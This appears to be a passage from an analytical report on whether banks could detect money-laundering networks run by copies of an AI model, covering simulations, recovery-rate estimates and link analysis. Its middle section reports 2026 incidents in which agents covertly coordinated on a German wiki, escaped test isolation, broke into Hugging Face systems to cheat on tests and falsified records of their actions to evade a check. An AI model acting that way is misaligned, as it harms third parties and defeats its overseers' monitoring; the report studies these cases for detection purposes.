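Launderers can also change their behaviour. In one experiment by Östman and colleagues, simulated launderers used three patterns for eight weeks and then switched to others. Models trained on the first eight weeks became less accurate as the new patterns took over, though their accuracy recovered temporarily during the transition because the new patterns began with the same fan-in and fan-out movements as the old ones. The experiment probably understates the problem, because the researchers planned the switch in advance, while a real criminal might see which accounts the bank had caught and adjust.

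None of these tests used AI agents as launderers, but simulated launderers may be closer to copies of a model than to people in how much they repeat themselves. Hertha's 2,000 schemes followed ten patterns, and software probably repeated each pattern more faithfully than separate criminals would. If copies of a model were equally repetitive, banks with good labels might detect them at rates like Hertha's. But an agent that responds to each bank's procedures and each account's history could vary much more than a template does. Researchers could measure this by having instances of a model and human volunteers run accounts in the same simulator, then comparing how many of each the detectors caught.

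## Observations of agents and linked accounts in live systems

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like that, and there is no confirmed case of AI agents laundering money. In 2026, however, large numbers of agents acted together on real websites and company networks without their developers' permission, and investigators had to work out what they were and who ran them. An AI company has also described how it searched its customer accounts for groups secretly run by one operator. These cases indicate which traces investigators relied on in practice, but they don't give a detection rate for banks.

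### A message board on a quiet wiki

On 4 September 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that thousands of AI agents had used a small German wiki to pass messages. Murtuza (2026) analysed the data the group released in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*. The agents posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names over roughly six weeks, though Fortune (2026) puts the period at about two months. In their posts, agents described themselves as OpenAI models doing research tasks on the web. They had to answer questions in timed rounds, and they used the wiki to share answers and a way round their network restrictions.

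The agents wrote in a shared jargon. Of the 14,591 recorded edits, about 20% contain the word "relay", 21% refer to numbered rounds, and 25% have a signature line with the agent's name. Anyone who knew this jargon could have found much of the network with a text search. But the agents were reading each other's posts and doing similar tasks, so they may have picked up the jargon from each other. The shared jargon therefore isn't evidence that copies of a model would write alike without contact.

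The agents also differed from one another. When Murtuza grouped them by behaviour, the larger group mostly passed messages, while the smaller group made more edits and connected to more of the other agents. The groups were moderately distinct, with a separation score of 0.525 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The agents were easy to notice because almost nobody else used the wiki. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. A volunteer moderator discovered the posts on 2 June and spent weeks deleting them by hand. Nobody publicly reported whose agents they seemed to be until September.

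That identification rests partly on what the agents wrote about themselves and partly on the infrastructure they used. ICTbusiness reports the investigators' finding that 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Many other companies also use Azure, so this supports the agents' statements but would not identify OpenAI without them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the agents only as "believed to be OpenAI's". The public data cannot settle whether the agents were OpenAI's, because they contain only five partial network addresses, each belonging to a different agent. Murtuza considered these too few to test whether the agents shared equipment.

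After the report was published, researchers found similar activity on at least 12 other sites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Their search resembled link analysis because they could compare other sites with one confirmed case. But the agents had written their messages on public pages, which made the search far easier than it would be for a bank.

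### Testing the wiki edits for coordination

Anybody who reads the posts can see that the agents were cooperating. Murtuza also tested whether the timing of the edits alone would reveal this. That test is closer to a bank's position, since a bank can see when accounts are active but usually can't read what their operators write to each other.

The test counts pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours by different agents. For example, if agent A edits a page twice in a day and agent B edits it once, two of the three possible pairs are between different agents. If agents often respond to each other, such pairs should be common. Some would occur on any busy page, however, so the test needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like without coordination. Murtuza's null model leaves every edit in place and reassigns the agents' names at random. The test repeats this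 2,000 times and counts the pairs between different agents each time.

The p value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, that have at least as many of these pairs as the real data. The first analysis gave 0.0004998, or 1 in 2,001, the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles, because no shuffle had as many of these pairs as the real data. A mistake produced this result, which looked like very strong evidence of coordination.

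The program had kept only the pairs whose real authors differed, so all 2,286,667 pairs in the test were between different agents before any shuffling. In the small example, the program would drop the pair of A with A and count two pairs out of two. If a shuffle then reassigns the names as B, A, A, one of those pairs becomes A with A and the count falls to one. No shuffle can produce more pairs between different agents than the real order, whatever the agents did. Murtuza noticed the problem only because the number of pairs between different agents equaled the total number of pairs.

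For the corrected test, Murtuza chose the pairs without looking at the names. Excluding a few very busy pages, there were 27,162 pairs among agents with at least five edits, of which 24,052 (88.55%) were between different agents. The new test was two-sided, so it could detect unusually low counts as well as unusually high ones. Its p value was about 0.001, again the lowest possible, but this time the real count was lower than in the shuffles. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on. The result had the same direction and p value at all four activity thresholds Murtuza tried.

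This result doesn't rule out coordination, because the test had little chance of detecting it. The test covered 606 agents, and if each had made the same number of edits, random shuffling would put different agents in about 99.8% of pairs. Coordination could raise that figure by only 0.2 percentage points, while every agent that edited its own page twice would lower it. Murtuza acknowledges that the test's power was limited, but did not run the quadratic assignment procedure, a more elaborate method that preserves more of the structure of who edits alongside whom when it shuffles the names.

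A bank that looked only at when accounts were active could make the same mistake. It might mainly detect each account's own routine, even if the accounts were obviously working together in messages it couldn't see.

Murtuza describes three other pitfalls. One was labelling each edit only by the first rule it matched. The broadest rule applied whenever a different agent had made the previous edit to the page within 24 hours. It covered 62% of edits and left four rarer categories empty. Murtuza replaced the labels with seven yes-or-no signals, so an edit could count towards several.

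The search for messages between agents had a similar fault. A list of general words such as "message" and "reply" matched only 33 of 13,692 edits. Murtuza then read a sample of posts, added the words the agents used, and found 4,320 matching edits (31.6%). A bank that decided in advance what AI agents' behaviour would look like could miss nearly all of it, and might take the low count as reassurance.

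The program also mishandled the data. It removed agents with few edits before searching for agents who had restored deleted pages, even though that search was meant to catch agents who appeared only briefly. Page names also differed between two of the files, so none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page's history. After Murtuza corrected this, 3,969 did. Banks also have to join records from different systems, and a launderer may use an account only a few times. If a bank filters out little-used accounts first, it could discard the evidence it needs.

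The last pitfall concerned pages that nearly every visitor edits, such as the welcome page. Adding eight of them to the test raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, and the share of pairs that linked different agents from 89% to 95%. In a payment network, a supermarket or a large employer has the same effect, because it connects thousands of people who have nothing else in common. Murtuza first deleted these pages from the whole analysis. But one of them was almost certainly the wiki's front page, which the agents had repeatedly vandalised and the moderator had restored at least nine times. Murtuza therefore put the pages back and excluded them only from the tests they distorted.

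Several findings held up after the corrections. Nearly a third of the edits carried messages between agents. The data directly record 62 edits, by 53 different agents, that restored something the moderator had deleted. Pages also received an average of 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Murtuza interprets this as a sign that the deletions discouraged the agents, but the moderator may have deleted pages soon after agents had written on them, in which case activity would have dropped anyway. The deletions also came from one person working through one wiki, and treating thousands of related events as independent makes a p value far too small.

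The study has no human spammers to compare with the agents, so it can't show whether the agents were more alike than a human group would have been.

### How alike the Hugging Face attackers were

In a separate incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

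Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it. Many of the other agents had presumably stopped running before it began, so the 500 of 1,200 that didn't take part are probably poor evidence that copies of a model often make different choices. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% soon after one agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. The agents were reading the same board and all wanted a way to cheat on their tests.

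The small number of agents that reached the board is better evidence of divergence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and those that looked for a way to cheat usually had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed. Copies of the same model therefore behaved very differently depending on their circumstances. Copies in a laundering network could diverge for the same reason, because one might have an account that works smoothly while another has to deal with a blocked payment and a call from the bank.

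The attackers also divided up the work, with some coordinating and others specialising in one part of the attack. Before the attack began, one agent had already become the main organiser of the cheating effort, and it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Copies with different jobs leave different traces, so a search for accounts that behave identically might find only those with the same job.

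The agents were uniform in some respects, though. Nearly all of their messages began with the same two letters, and Wijk and colleagues used that prefix to pick about 1.2 million entries out of 20 million. The prefix seems to have spread by imitation, like the jargon on the wiki. Anyone with access to the board could have used the prefix as a fingerprint, but Hugging Face did not have access.

Two episodes suggest that copies may also repeat each other without contact. The agent that created the main message board didn't know that others had set up a different one a few hours earlier. Later, an agent created a personal mailbox for receiving replies, and about five hours after that another agent came up with the same idea, independently in the view of Wijk and colleagues.

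OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 may explain the repeated message boards. The company had trained the model to collaborate with other agents, and part of the training happened while agents were already using an unauthorised board. If the habit came from training, every copy would have it. This supports step 4 of the counterargument, that copies act alike, but the evidence is only a couple of anecdotes. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to search the records, and they warn that those agents made mistakes, some of which may have gone unnoticed.

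### How investigators connected the evidence

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when the language models it uses to sort through security data connected several suspicious signals (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was behind them, probably one built on a harness for security research. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model the agents were running or who was responsible.

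OpenAI had already missed two chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test and found them using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had caused a system to fail. OpenAI shut down that system and made some repairs, but the managers in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the message board was, and testing resumed on 7 July. Better detection would have made little difference, because OpenAI had detected the activity both times and misjudged how to respond.

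An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate. It concerned unusual requests within OpenAI's own systems and had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. Investigators then found that agents had been storing files in a single account at another company. Some files contained Hugging Face credentials, and when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the name of an OpenAI server.

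All of these links came from shared infrastructure and stolen material, and nobody had to recognise the habits of a particular model. OpenAI says that the matching credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It was right to be cautious, since unrelated attackers can get hold of the same stolen credentials. An unrelated attacker would be much less likely to use both the same storage account and an OpenAI server, so that link is stronger evidence.

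Neither company could have made the connection alone, because OpenAI had the agents and the files while Hugging Face had the record of the attack. The operator's accounts in the earlier example are similarly split between banks. OpenAI and Hugging Face had good reason to compare their findings immediately, but two banks with one slightly suspicious account each might never do so.

The case also supports the earlier calculation that a less uniform network may be more likely to lose its first account. Agents in different test runs did different things, and although the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger an alert at OpenAI, another set of actions later did. But the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face on 13 July and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a launderer would have had a week to move the money.

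At least one clue came earlier. On 10 July, the day before the attack got going, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. That check blocked individual requests but did not reveal that hundreds of agents were behind them.

Some of the agents tried to conceal what they were doing. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts. They wrongly believed that an automated system would read the records and fail them for cheating. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were never trying to deceive humans. They began working on a disguise by themselves because they expected a check, whereas discussions of randomisation usually assume that a human operator decides to disguise the agents. The disguise left the storage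 account and the server name in Hugging Face's records.

### Linked accounts at Anthropic

The searches described so far started with an intrusion or a flood of posts. AI companies also look for accounts that seem ordinary individually but share a hidden operator, which is closer to a search for mule accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model, Claude, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is common, but Anthropic's terms forbid it for this purpose, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

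The table shows what Anthropic reports about each campaign.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns of use, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
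| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

The accounts in these campaigns and honest customers all used Claude, so Anthropic had to find something else that only the accounts in one campaign shared.

Behaviour was part of what linked the accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is harmless, but unrelated customers would not send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The prompts were alike because the operator needed a particular kind of answer in large quantities, and rewording them would not change that.

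Anthropic, however, relied mostly on technical records such as network addresses and request metadata to attribute the campaigns to specific companies. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are the traces a bank could most easily look for, but Anthropic mentions them only for DeepSeek's campaign, which was much smaller than the other two and made up less than 1% of the exchanges.

Moonshot used several types of account and several ways of reaching Claude, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognise the campaign as a coordinated operation. Anthropic still identified the operator, because the metadata pointed to Moonshot's staff. This is one of the few reports on how varied accounts affect detection in a real case, and it fits the laboratory finding that variation weakens some clues but leaves others intact. Anthropic doesn't say how much longer the search took as a result, or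 how many of the accounts it missed.

The companies also bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from its other customers. A device or payment method shared by these accounts would lead an investigator to the reseller, but the investigator would still have to work out which requests came from which customer. A mule network that launders money for several criminals would pose the same problem. When Anthropic banned one of these accounts, the reseller replaced it with another, so bans did not necessarily stop the traffic.

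Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model. A detector trained on the earlier requests might have performed poorly on the new ones, although Anthropic was already watching these accounts.

All of this is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check the attributions because the underlying records aren't public, although Anthropic says other companies corroborated some of them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It also doesn't say how many honest customers it wrongly suspected. Companies can report only the campaigns they detect, so a collection of such reports would make link analysis look more reliable than it is.

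Anthropic could also examine the full text of every request, an advantage that banks lack. For a bank, the equivalent would be knowing why each customer was making each payment.

### Honest agents at banks

Agents stood out on the wiki because there was hardly any other activity. At banks, agent activity is becoming less unusual as more ordinary customers use agents. There seems to be no reliable count of these customers. Jones Walker reported downloads of Meta's agent, but that figure covers only one product, and some people who downloaded it may never have connected it to a bank account.

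Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, estimates that agents could handle between $190 billion and $385 billion of online shopping in the United States by 2030, according to the American trade newspaper Banker & Tradesman. Shopping is only part of what a bank's customers do. Kate Walton, who works on merchant services at J.P. Morgan Payments, told the newspaper that she expects this kind of commerce to develop faster than earlier online shopping did, though it "won't be at scale tomorrow". Her employer sells payment services and would benefit from that growth.

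Many banks still treat automation itself as a warning sign. Sheryl Shinn, the chief information officer of Hometown Financial Group, describes systems that examine a customer's typing rhythm, mouse movements and activity across channels, and block transactions they classify as a bot's. This rule made sense when honest customers almost never used bots, but it may now block a customer whose AI assistant is paying for groceries.

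Relaxing the rule makes a bank less likely to catch the first account that link analysis needs, but keeping it will turn away a growing number of honest customers and give analysts more false alarms to investigate.

Banks and payment companies are trying to avoid this choice by separating authorised agents from the rest. Visa, Mastercard, Fiserv and Remitly have joined a new Agentic Payments Alliance, which aims to set common standards on matters such as authorisation. Walton says banks will have to verify the agents themselves and learn to recognise when one is behaving abnormally. Some banks are also testing a system that lets customers name a trusted person who can confirm suspicious transactions.

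Most of these measures protect customers from payments they didn't want by checking whether the account holder gave the agent permission. In a laundering network, the account holder may well have given it, because a person who has lent an account to criminals can also authorise an agent to use it.

Walton's suggestion about abnormal behaviour could be more useful against laundering. A bank that knew how each common assistant normally behaves could look more closely at agents that fit none of those patterns, including ones in an unusual private harness. This would reduce the base-rate problem but not remove it, and a launderer could still avoid standing out by using a common assistant.

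Some institutions offer their own agents. Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts has one called Chelsea that lets customers move money and make loan payments. An institution that runs its own agent can know which customer is using it and keep a full record of what it does. If most honest customers used their bank's agent, outside agents would be rarer and so a stronger sign of possible crime. But people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find bargains and review their finances, and may not want a separate assistant for each bank.

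## Estimates of how much laundering gets through, and whether they fit AI agents

The worry about AI agents starts from published figures suggesting that human criminals keep 98% or more of their money. According to step 7 of the counterargument, such figures overstate what copies of one model would get away with. Whether they do depends on what the figures measure. Most measure how much money the authorities finally take from criminals, which could be far less than the amount banks and investigators notice.

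### What each estimate divides by what

The best-known figure comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, combined earlier studies and concluded that crime generated about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6% of world GDP. They put the part available for laundering through the financial system at $1.6 trillion. They then took American government data on seizures connected with money laundering, which came to $3.1 billion in 38 countries. The calculation is:

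$3.1 billion / $1,600 billion = 0.19%, or about 0.2%

The $1.6 trillion estimate covers the whole world, but many countries supplied no figure for seizures, and more than 80% of the recorded seizures took place in North America. Complete records would raise the rate by an unknown amount. Pietschmann and Walker give a range of $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion for the money available for laundering, which would put the rate between 0.13% and 0.26%. They warn that all such totals are only orders of magnitude.

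Their wording is also inconsistent. In one chapter they write that less than 1% of laundered money is "detected", and in the conclusions that less than 1% is "seized". The data are about seizures. If a bank detects laundering and closes the account, and the launderer takes the balance elsewhere, the detection adds nothing to the $3.1 billion.

Pietschmann and Walker compare the 0.2% with the share of illicit drugs that police and customs seize, which is more than 20% for opiates and more than 40% for cocaine. They ask whether launderers are so much smarter than traffickers, and blame the gap on countries that fail to apply the rules. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that cocaine is illegal wherever an officer finds it, while someone has to prove that money came from crime, because it looks the same either way.

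The European figure is higher. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) draws on a survey of asset recovery offices, the national agencies that trace and seize criminal property. It estimates that EU countries confiscated about €1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, or 1.1% of the €110 billion a year in revenue from illicit markets. They provisionally froze about twice as much, or 2.2%. Europol concludes that the other 98.9% of criminal profits "remain at the disposal of criminals".

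The €1.2 billion is itself an extrapolation. Only 15 offices supplied figures for confiscations. Europol left out the highest and the lowest, calculated confiscations as a share of GDP for the rest (0.009%), and applied that share to the whole EU. Leaving out the highest greatly lowered the estimate, because one office reported between €1.5 billion and €4.0 billion in every year, more than the estimate for the entire EU. Some offices reported all the assets they held instead of what they had taken that year, which may explain these large figures.

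Timing is another problem, because courts typically confiscate property three to six years after the police freeze it. In some countries, victims also get back a significant amount of seized money before the final judgment, and that money doesn't count as confiscated. Some of the 98.9% is therefore no longer in criminals' hands.

Most of the difference between the European and UN rates comes from their estimates of total criminal proceeds. Europol's €110 billion is 0.9% of EU GDP, while the UN total is 3.6% of world GDP. If European crime also generated 3.6% of GDP, the same confiscations would be 0.25% of proceeds, close to the UN rate. Europol attributes the difference to having divided by all proceeds, while the UN divided only by the laundered part. That can't be right, because dividing by the smaller amount would make the UN rate higher, not lower.

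Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, makes the starkest claim, that AML policy has less than 0.1% impact on criminal finances. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), the authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion in criminal funds, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. "Impact" is a broad word for this fraction, which leaves out the arrests that follow a bank's report, the crimes that people don't commit because the money would be hard to use, and the fees that criminals pay to launderers.

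In an ACC Docket interview, *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*, Pol reports that countries intercept between 0.1% and 3.3% of criminal funds. An article on the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz also presents the UN and Europol figures as interception rates. A reader could easily conclude that the controls never detected the rest of the money.

These estimates support each other less than they seem to, because they all divide an incomplete record of recovered money by a total that nobody has measured directly.

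No newer recovery rate for the world or the EU seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *The Money Laundering Surge Crypto Enforcement Gaps*, by the risk consultancy Kroll, puts illicit financial flows in 2025 at $5.5 trillion and laundering linked to cryptocurrency at $158 billion. Neither total has a matching figure for money recovered. The lower rate produced by dividing 2010 seizures by 2025 flows would be meaningless.

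### A test that doesn't need a total

The well-known study *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, avoids the problem by testing whether firms follow the rules. The researchers posed as customers who wanted to buy a shell company anonymously, which is a company with no real business that can hold bank accounts and property for a hidden owner. International standards prohibit such anonymous purchases. Some of the invented customers were low-risk, while others appeared to be money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. According to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, the researchers used 21 fictitious identities to send 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms that set up companies.

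They measured how often a firm would go ahead without proof of identity. They published the results as a book in 2014, and Sharman calls the findings "worrying and counter-intuitive" in *Global Shell Games* (2014) on the Global Anticorruption Blog. Allred, Findley and colleagues' *Anonymous shell companies* reports some of the same team's evidence, covering 1,639 firms in 176 countries. A substantial number of firms were willing to ignore the standards, and firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied less than firms in developing countries.

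The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total to over 12,000 requests. Findley (2022) compares the results with changes in each country's law to test whether tighter rules change what firms do. The initial findings suggest that they do in some important respects. If so, a failure rate from 2014 could be out of date in countries that have since tightened their rules.

The advantage of this design is that the researchers invented every customer, so they knew the truth about each one. But the result is a share of firms, which can't be converted into a share of criminal money. It also concerns company formation, which happens before any bank sees a payment. A firm that asks for no documents will serve an AI agent as readily as a person.

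### The criticism that the totals are guesses

*Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* (Levi, Reuter and Halliday, 2018) argues that there are no credible estimates of the total amount laundered, globally or nationally, or of most of the harms that AML is supposed to prevent. It also argues that governments have made little effort to find out whether the controls achieve their aims. Reuter had been making a similar complaint since the 1980s. Europol uses his phrase "mythical numbers" for estimates of organised crime that rest on unclear data and methods, although it has to use one of these estimates itself.

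Pietschmann and Walker note that the studies they reviewed reached similar totals, but this is weak evidence that the totals are right. The head of the International Monetary Fund suggested in 1998 that laundering amounted to between 2% and 5% of world GDP, and researchers were still citing that range more than ten years later. Some of them may have been more willing to trust results that fell inside it.

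The usual reply is that the totals would have to be wildly wrong to change the conclusion. Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" but maintains that the gap between the policy's aims and results is huge. Even if the true amount laundered were a tenth of the UN figure, or $160 billion, seizures of $3.1 billion would be only about 2% of it. Seizures would reach half only if the world laundered about $6 billion a year, and Pietschmann and Walker, using a model, estimate laundered profits from cocaine alone at $53 billion.

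The reply works for recovery, so it's reasonable to believe that the authorities recover at most a few per cent of criminal money. It doesn't work for detection because the amount that the controls detected is unknown, and a better estimate of the total wouldn't supply it. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, tried several ways of judging the system and concluded, more cautiously than Pol, that it seems far from effective but that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

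### Why low recovery need not mean low detection

Money has to pass through several stages between a bank's first alert and a confiscation order. Suppose launderers move €1,000 million through a country's banks and monitoring flags 20% of it, or €200 million. Investigators take up a quarter of that, €50 million. By the time they get a freezing order, only a fifth of that is still in accounts they can reach, so they freeze €10 million. The courts confiscate half. The authorities recover €5 million, or 0.5% of the laundered money, although the banks flagged 40 times as much.

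The last of these shares is based on Europol's finding that about half of frozen assets are eventually confiscated. The others are invented, and very different values would fit the same recovery rate. Project Hertha's simulated banks found 44% of illicit accounts, which shows how far detection could exceed 1% or 2%, though it isn't an estimate for real banks.

The rate at which banks detect laundering could also be lower than the recovery rate. Police may find a dealer's money by raiding a house or through an informant, and that money counts as recovered even if no bank noticed anything. The recovery rate therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the detection rate.

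The link analysis formula in the counterargument uses p, the chance that monitoring catches an account. A published recovery rate measures something different, so it cannot be used as p. The illustrative 2% is close to Europol's 2.2% for frozen assets only by coincidence.

### Where likeness among copies would help

The counterargument claims an advantage for the authorities, but that advantage is much greater at some stages of their work than at others.

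Likeness would be easiest to act on at onboarding, because the accounts hold no criminal money yet. However, each firm may see only a few of an operator's messages. In the shell-company experiment, each of the 21 invented identities sent about 355 emails on average, so anyone who saw them all would have noticed the repetition. But the average firm received only two. A bank with 25 of an operator's applications has more to work with, since it can compare 300 pairs. It can compare only the information it asks for, though, and a provider that requests no documents collects very little. Comparing applications also would not catch accounts that real people opened themselves and later sold to the operator.

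As the theory section showed, similarity between accounts makes the others easier to trace once monitoring catches one, but it can also keep that first one from being caught.

At the reporting stage, the financial intelligence unit could notice that accounts reported by different banks share a device or behave in the same unusual way, but only if the reports contain the right details and a person or program compares them. A bank that describes the payments but not how the customer logged in omits most of the evidence that could distinguish copies of a model from anyone else.

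Link analysis could make the reporting problem worse. A bank that traces 24 accounts from one could file 24 more reports, when the intelligence unit already receives more than it can review. A single report covering the whole group would avoid this and be far more useful.

Investigators might benefit more than the bank does, because similarities between accounts can let them combine many small cases into a large one. Few police forces would pursue an account that handles $10,000 a month, but 35 such accounts with one operator handle $350,000 a month, which may be worth pursuing. Investigators could still map the whole network without identifying anyone to charge. EGAP notes that if a firm never asked who was buying a shell company, investigators often can't discover its real owner later.

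Similarities between copies do little to help the authorities recover money. In Pietschmann and Walker's model, about half of laundered cocaine profits leave the country where traffickers made them. Good evidence of a network might support a request to a foreign government, but it can't make that government act or bring back money that has moved on. Europol suggests that many frozen assets escape confiscation because they lose value during long proceedings or because prosecutors can't prove their criminal origin. Similar habits may show that two accounts share an operator, but they don't prove where the money came from.

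The published estimates measure recovery, the last stage of this process, where the similarity between copies of a model helps least. Banks could therefore become much better at finding AI-run accounts without much change in the recovery rate.

### A worked correction

The formula from the theory section gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be in accounts. Take a network of 35 accounts, with a 2% chance that monitoring catches each one and a 70% chance that link analysis finds each of the others after a first catch. If catches are independent, the chance that monitoring catches none of the 35 is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. The expected share lost is:

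2% + 70% × (98% − 49%) = 36%

Link analysis therefore reduces leakage, counted in accounts, from 98% to about 64%. This assumes that the banks sharing data can see the whole network. If they can see only 30% of it, link analysis reaches 30% as many accounts, so r effectively falls from 70% to 21% and leakage is about 88%.

The 88% leakage estimate is somewhat low because it assumes that the banks that share data learn of a first catch at any bank. If those banks have to start from accounts they catch themselves, they have only 10 or 11 chances instead of 35, and leakage is about 94%.

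These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on p. If banks detected a fifth of launderers' accounts (p = 20%), leakage with full sharing would be 24%, and likeness would ruin most networks. If p were 0.2%, the same as the UN's recovery rate, leakage would be 95%, because monitoring would rarely catch a first account. Mistaking the recovery rate for p would therefore lead to the conclusion that likeness hardly matters.

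The effect on recovered money would be much smaller. With full sharing, the share of accounts caught rises 18-fold, from 2% to 36%. If recovery rose by the same factor, the UN's estimate of 0.2% would become 3.6%, and criminals would still keep more than 96% of their money. Even this would require investigators and courts to handle 18 times as many accounts as successfully as they do now.

### Whether "overstate" is the right word

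The fall from 98% to 64% exaggerates the difference between AI agents and human launderers, because it compares copies that banks can link with accounts they can't link at all, and human networks leave links too. Findley and colleagues' 2014 book describes the GT Group, which formed shell companies that criminals used to launder money for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. A New Zealand court convicted Lu Zhang of 74 counts of giving a false address, then discharged her because she knew nothing of any other crimes. The same name and a false address had evidently appeared in many filings.

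Existing estimates already reflect such repetition, so the fair comparison is between copies and a human crew whose accounts are somewhat harder to link. The table shows leakage, measured in accounts, for the network of 35, with p fixed at 2%.

| Who runs the accounts | Banks see 30% of the network | Banks see all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human crew, r = 50% | 91% | 74% |
| Copies, r = 70% | 88% | 64% |
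| Copies, r = 70%, catches correlated at 0.1 | 93% | 81% |

If catches are independent, estimates based on the human crew overstate leakage for the copies by ten percentage points when banks see everything and by three when they see 30%. A modest correlation between catches reverses this, so that the copies lose fewer accounts than the humans. Human crews that reuse one routine would also have somewhat correlated catches, which would narrow the gap again.

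The correction shrinks further if the operator varies the copies or if honest customers use the same model. If the operator varies the copies enough to lower r from 70% to 50%, they become no easier to link than the human crew, although the greater variety may also raise the chance of a first catch. Honest customers lower r because a bank that wants to avoid accusing them needs stronger evidence and will miss some real links.

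Speed can also make link analysis less effective, because the bank may trace an account only after the money has gone. Suppose the copies have already emptied half of the accounts that the bank traces, while slower human crews have emptied only a fifth. Suppose also that every account holds the same amount, that the bank sees the whole network and that catches are independent. The copies then get about 81% of their money through and the humans about 79%, even though the copies lose more accounts.

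Low cost can help the operator too. An operator with cheap agents could use 70 accounts instead of 35 and send half as much through each. If that halved the chance of catching each account, leakage would stay at about 64%, because the bank would have twice as many accounts in which to make its first catch. But many rules raise an alert only above a fixed amount, so smaller payments could reduce the chance further. If it fell to a quarter of its original level, leakage would rise to about 79%. Accounts still cost money to open or buy, so cheap agents remove only part of the expense.

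Replacing human mules with agents may also deprive investigators of informants, whose evidence doesn't depend on how alike the agents are. Human mules want a share of the money, quarrel, get arrested for other things and sometimes talk to the police. Instances of a model don't have these reasons to inform on the operator, though they might refuse the work or report it, and people who have sold their accounts can still talk. No published leakage estimate separates cases that began with an informant from cases that began with a bank's alert, so it isn't possible to say how much detection would be lost.

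Whether the estimates overstate or understate AI evasion therefore depends on the estimate and on how the copies behave. Estimates based on human launderers would overstate it if a bank regularly learned of a first account from victims or the police, could compare login records with other banks, and acted before the money left. The copies would also have to be easier to link than a human crew. The overstatement could then be substantial in the number of accounts, though still small in the amount of money confiscated.

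The estimates would fit AI agents fairly well if the main obstacles to stopping laundering came after detection. If reports go unread and the money is abroad within hours, it makes little difference whether the bank linked three accounts or thirty. Recovery rates such as the UN's and Europol's are probably the closest fit in that case, because they already reflect everything that goes wrong after the first alert. The estimates would also fit if randomisation and honest agents made the copies about as hard to link as people.

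The estimates would understate AI evasion if copies shared habits that the monitoring rules missed, emptied their accounts before link analysis could find them, or made it cheap enough to keep every payment below the size that a bank checks. An operator could have all three advantages even if its accounts were easy to link, because investigators would either have no first account to start from or link the accounts too late.
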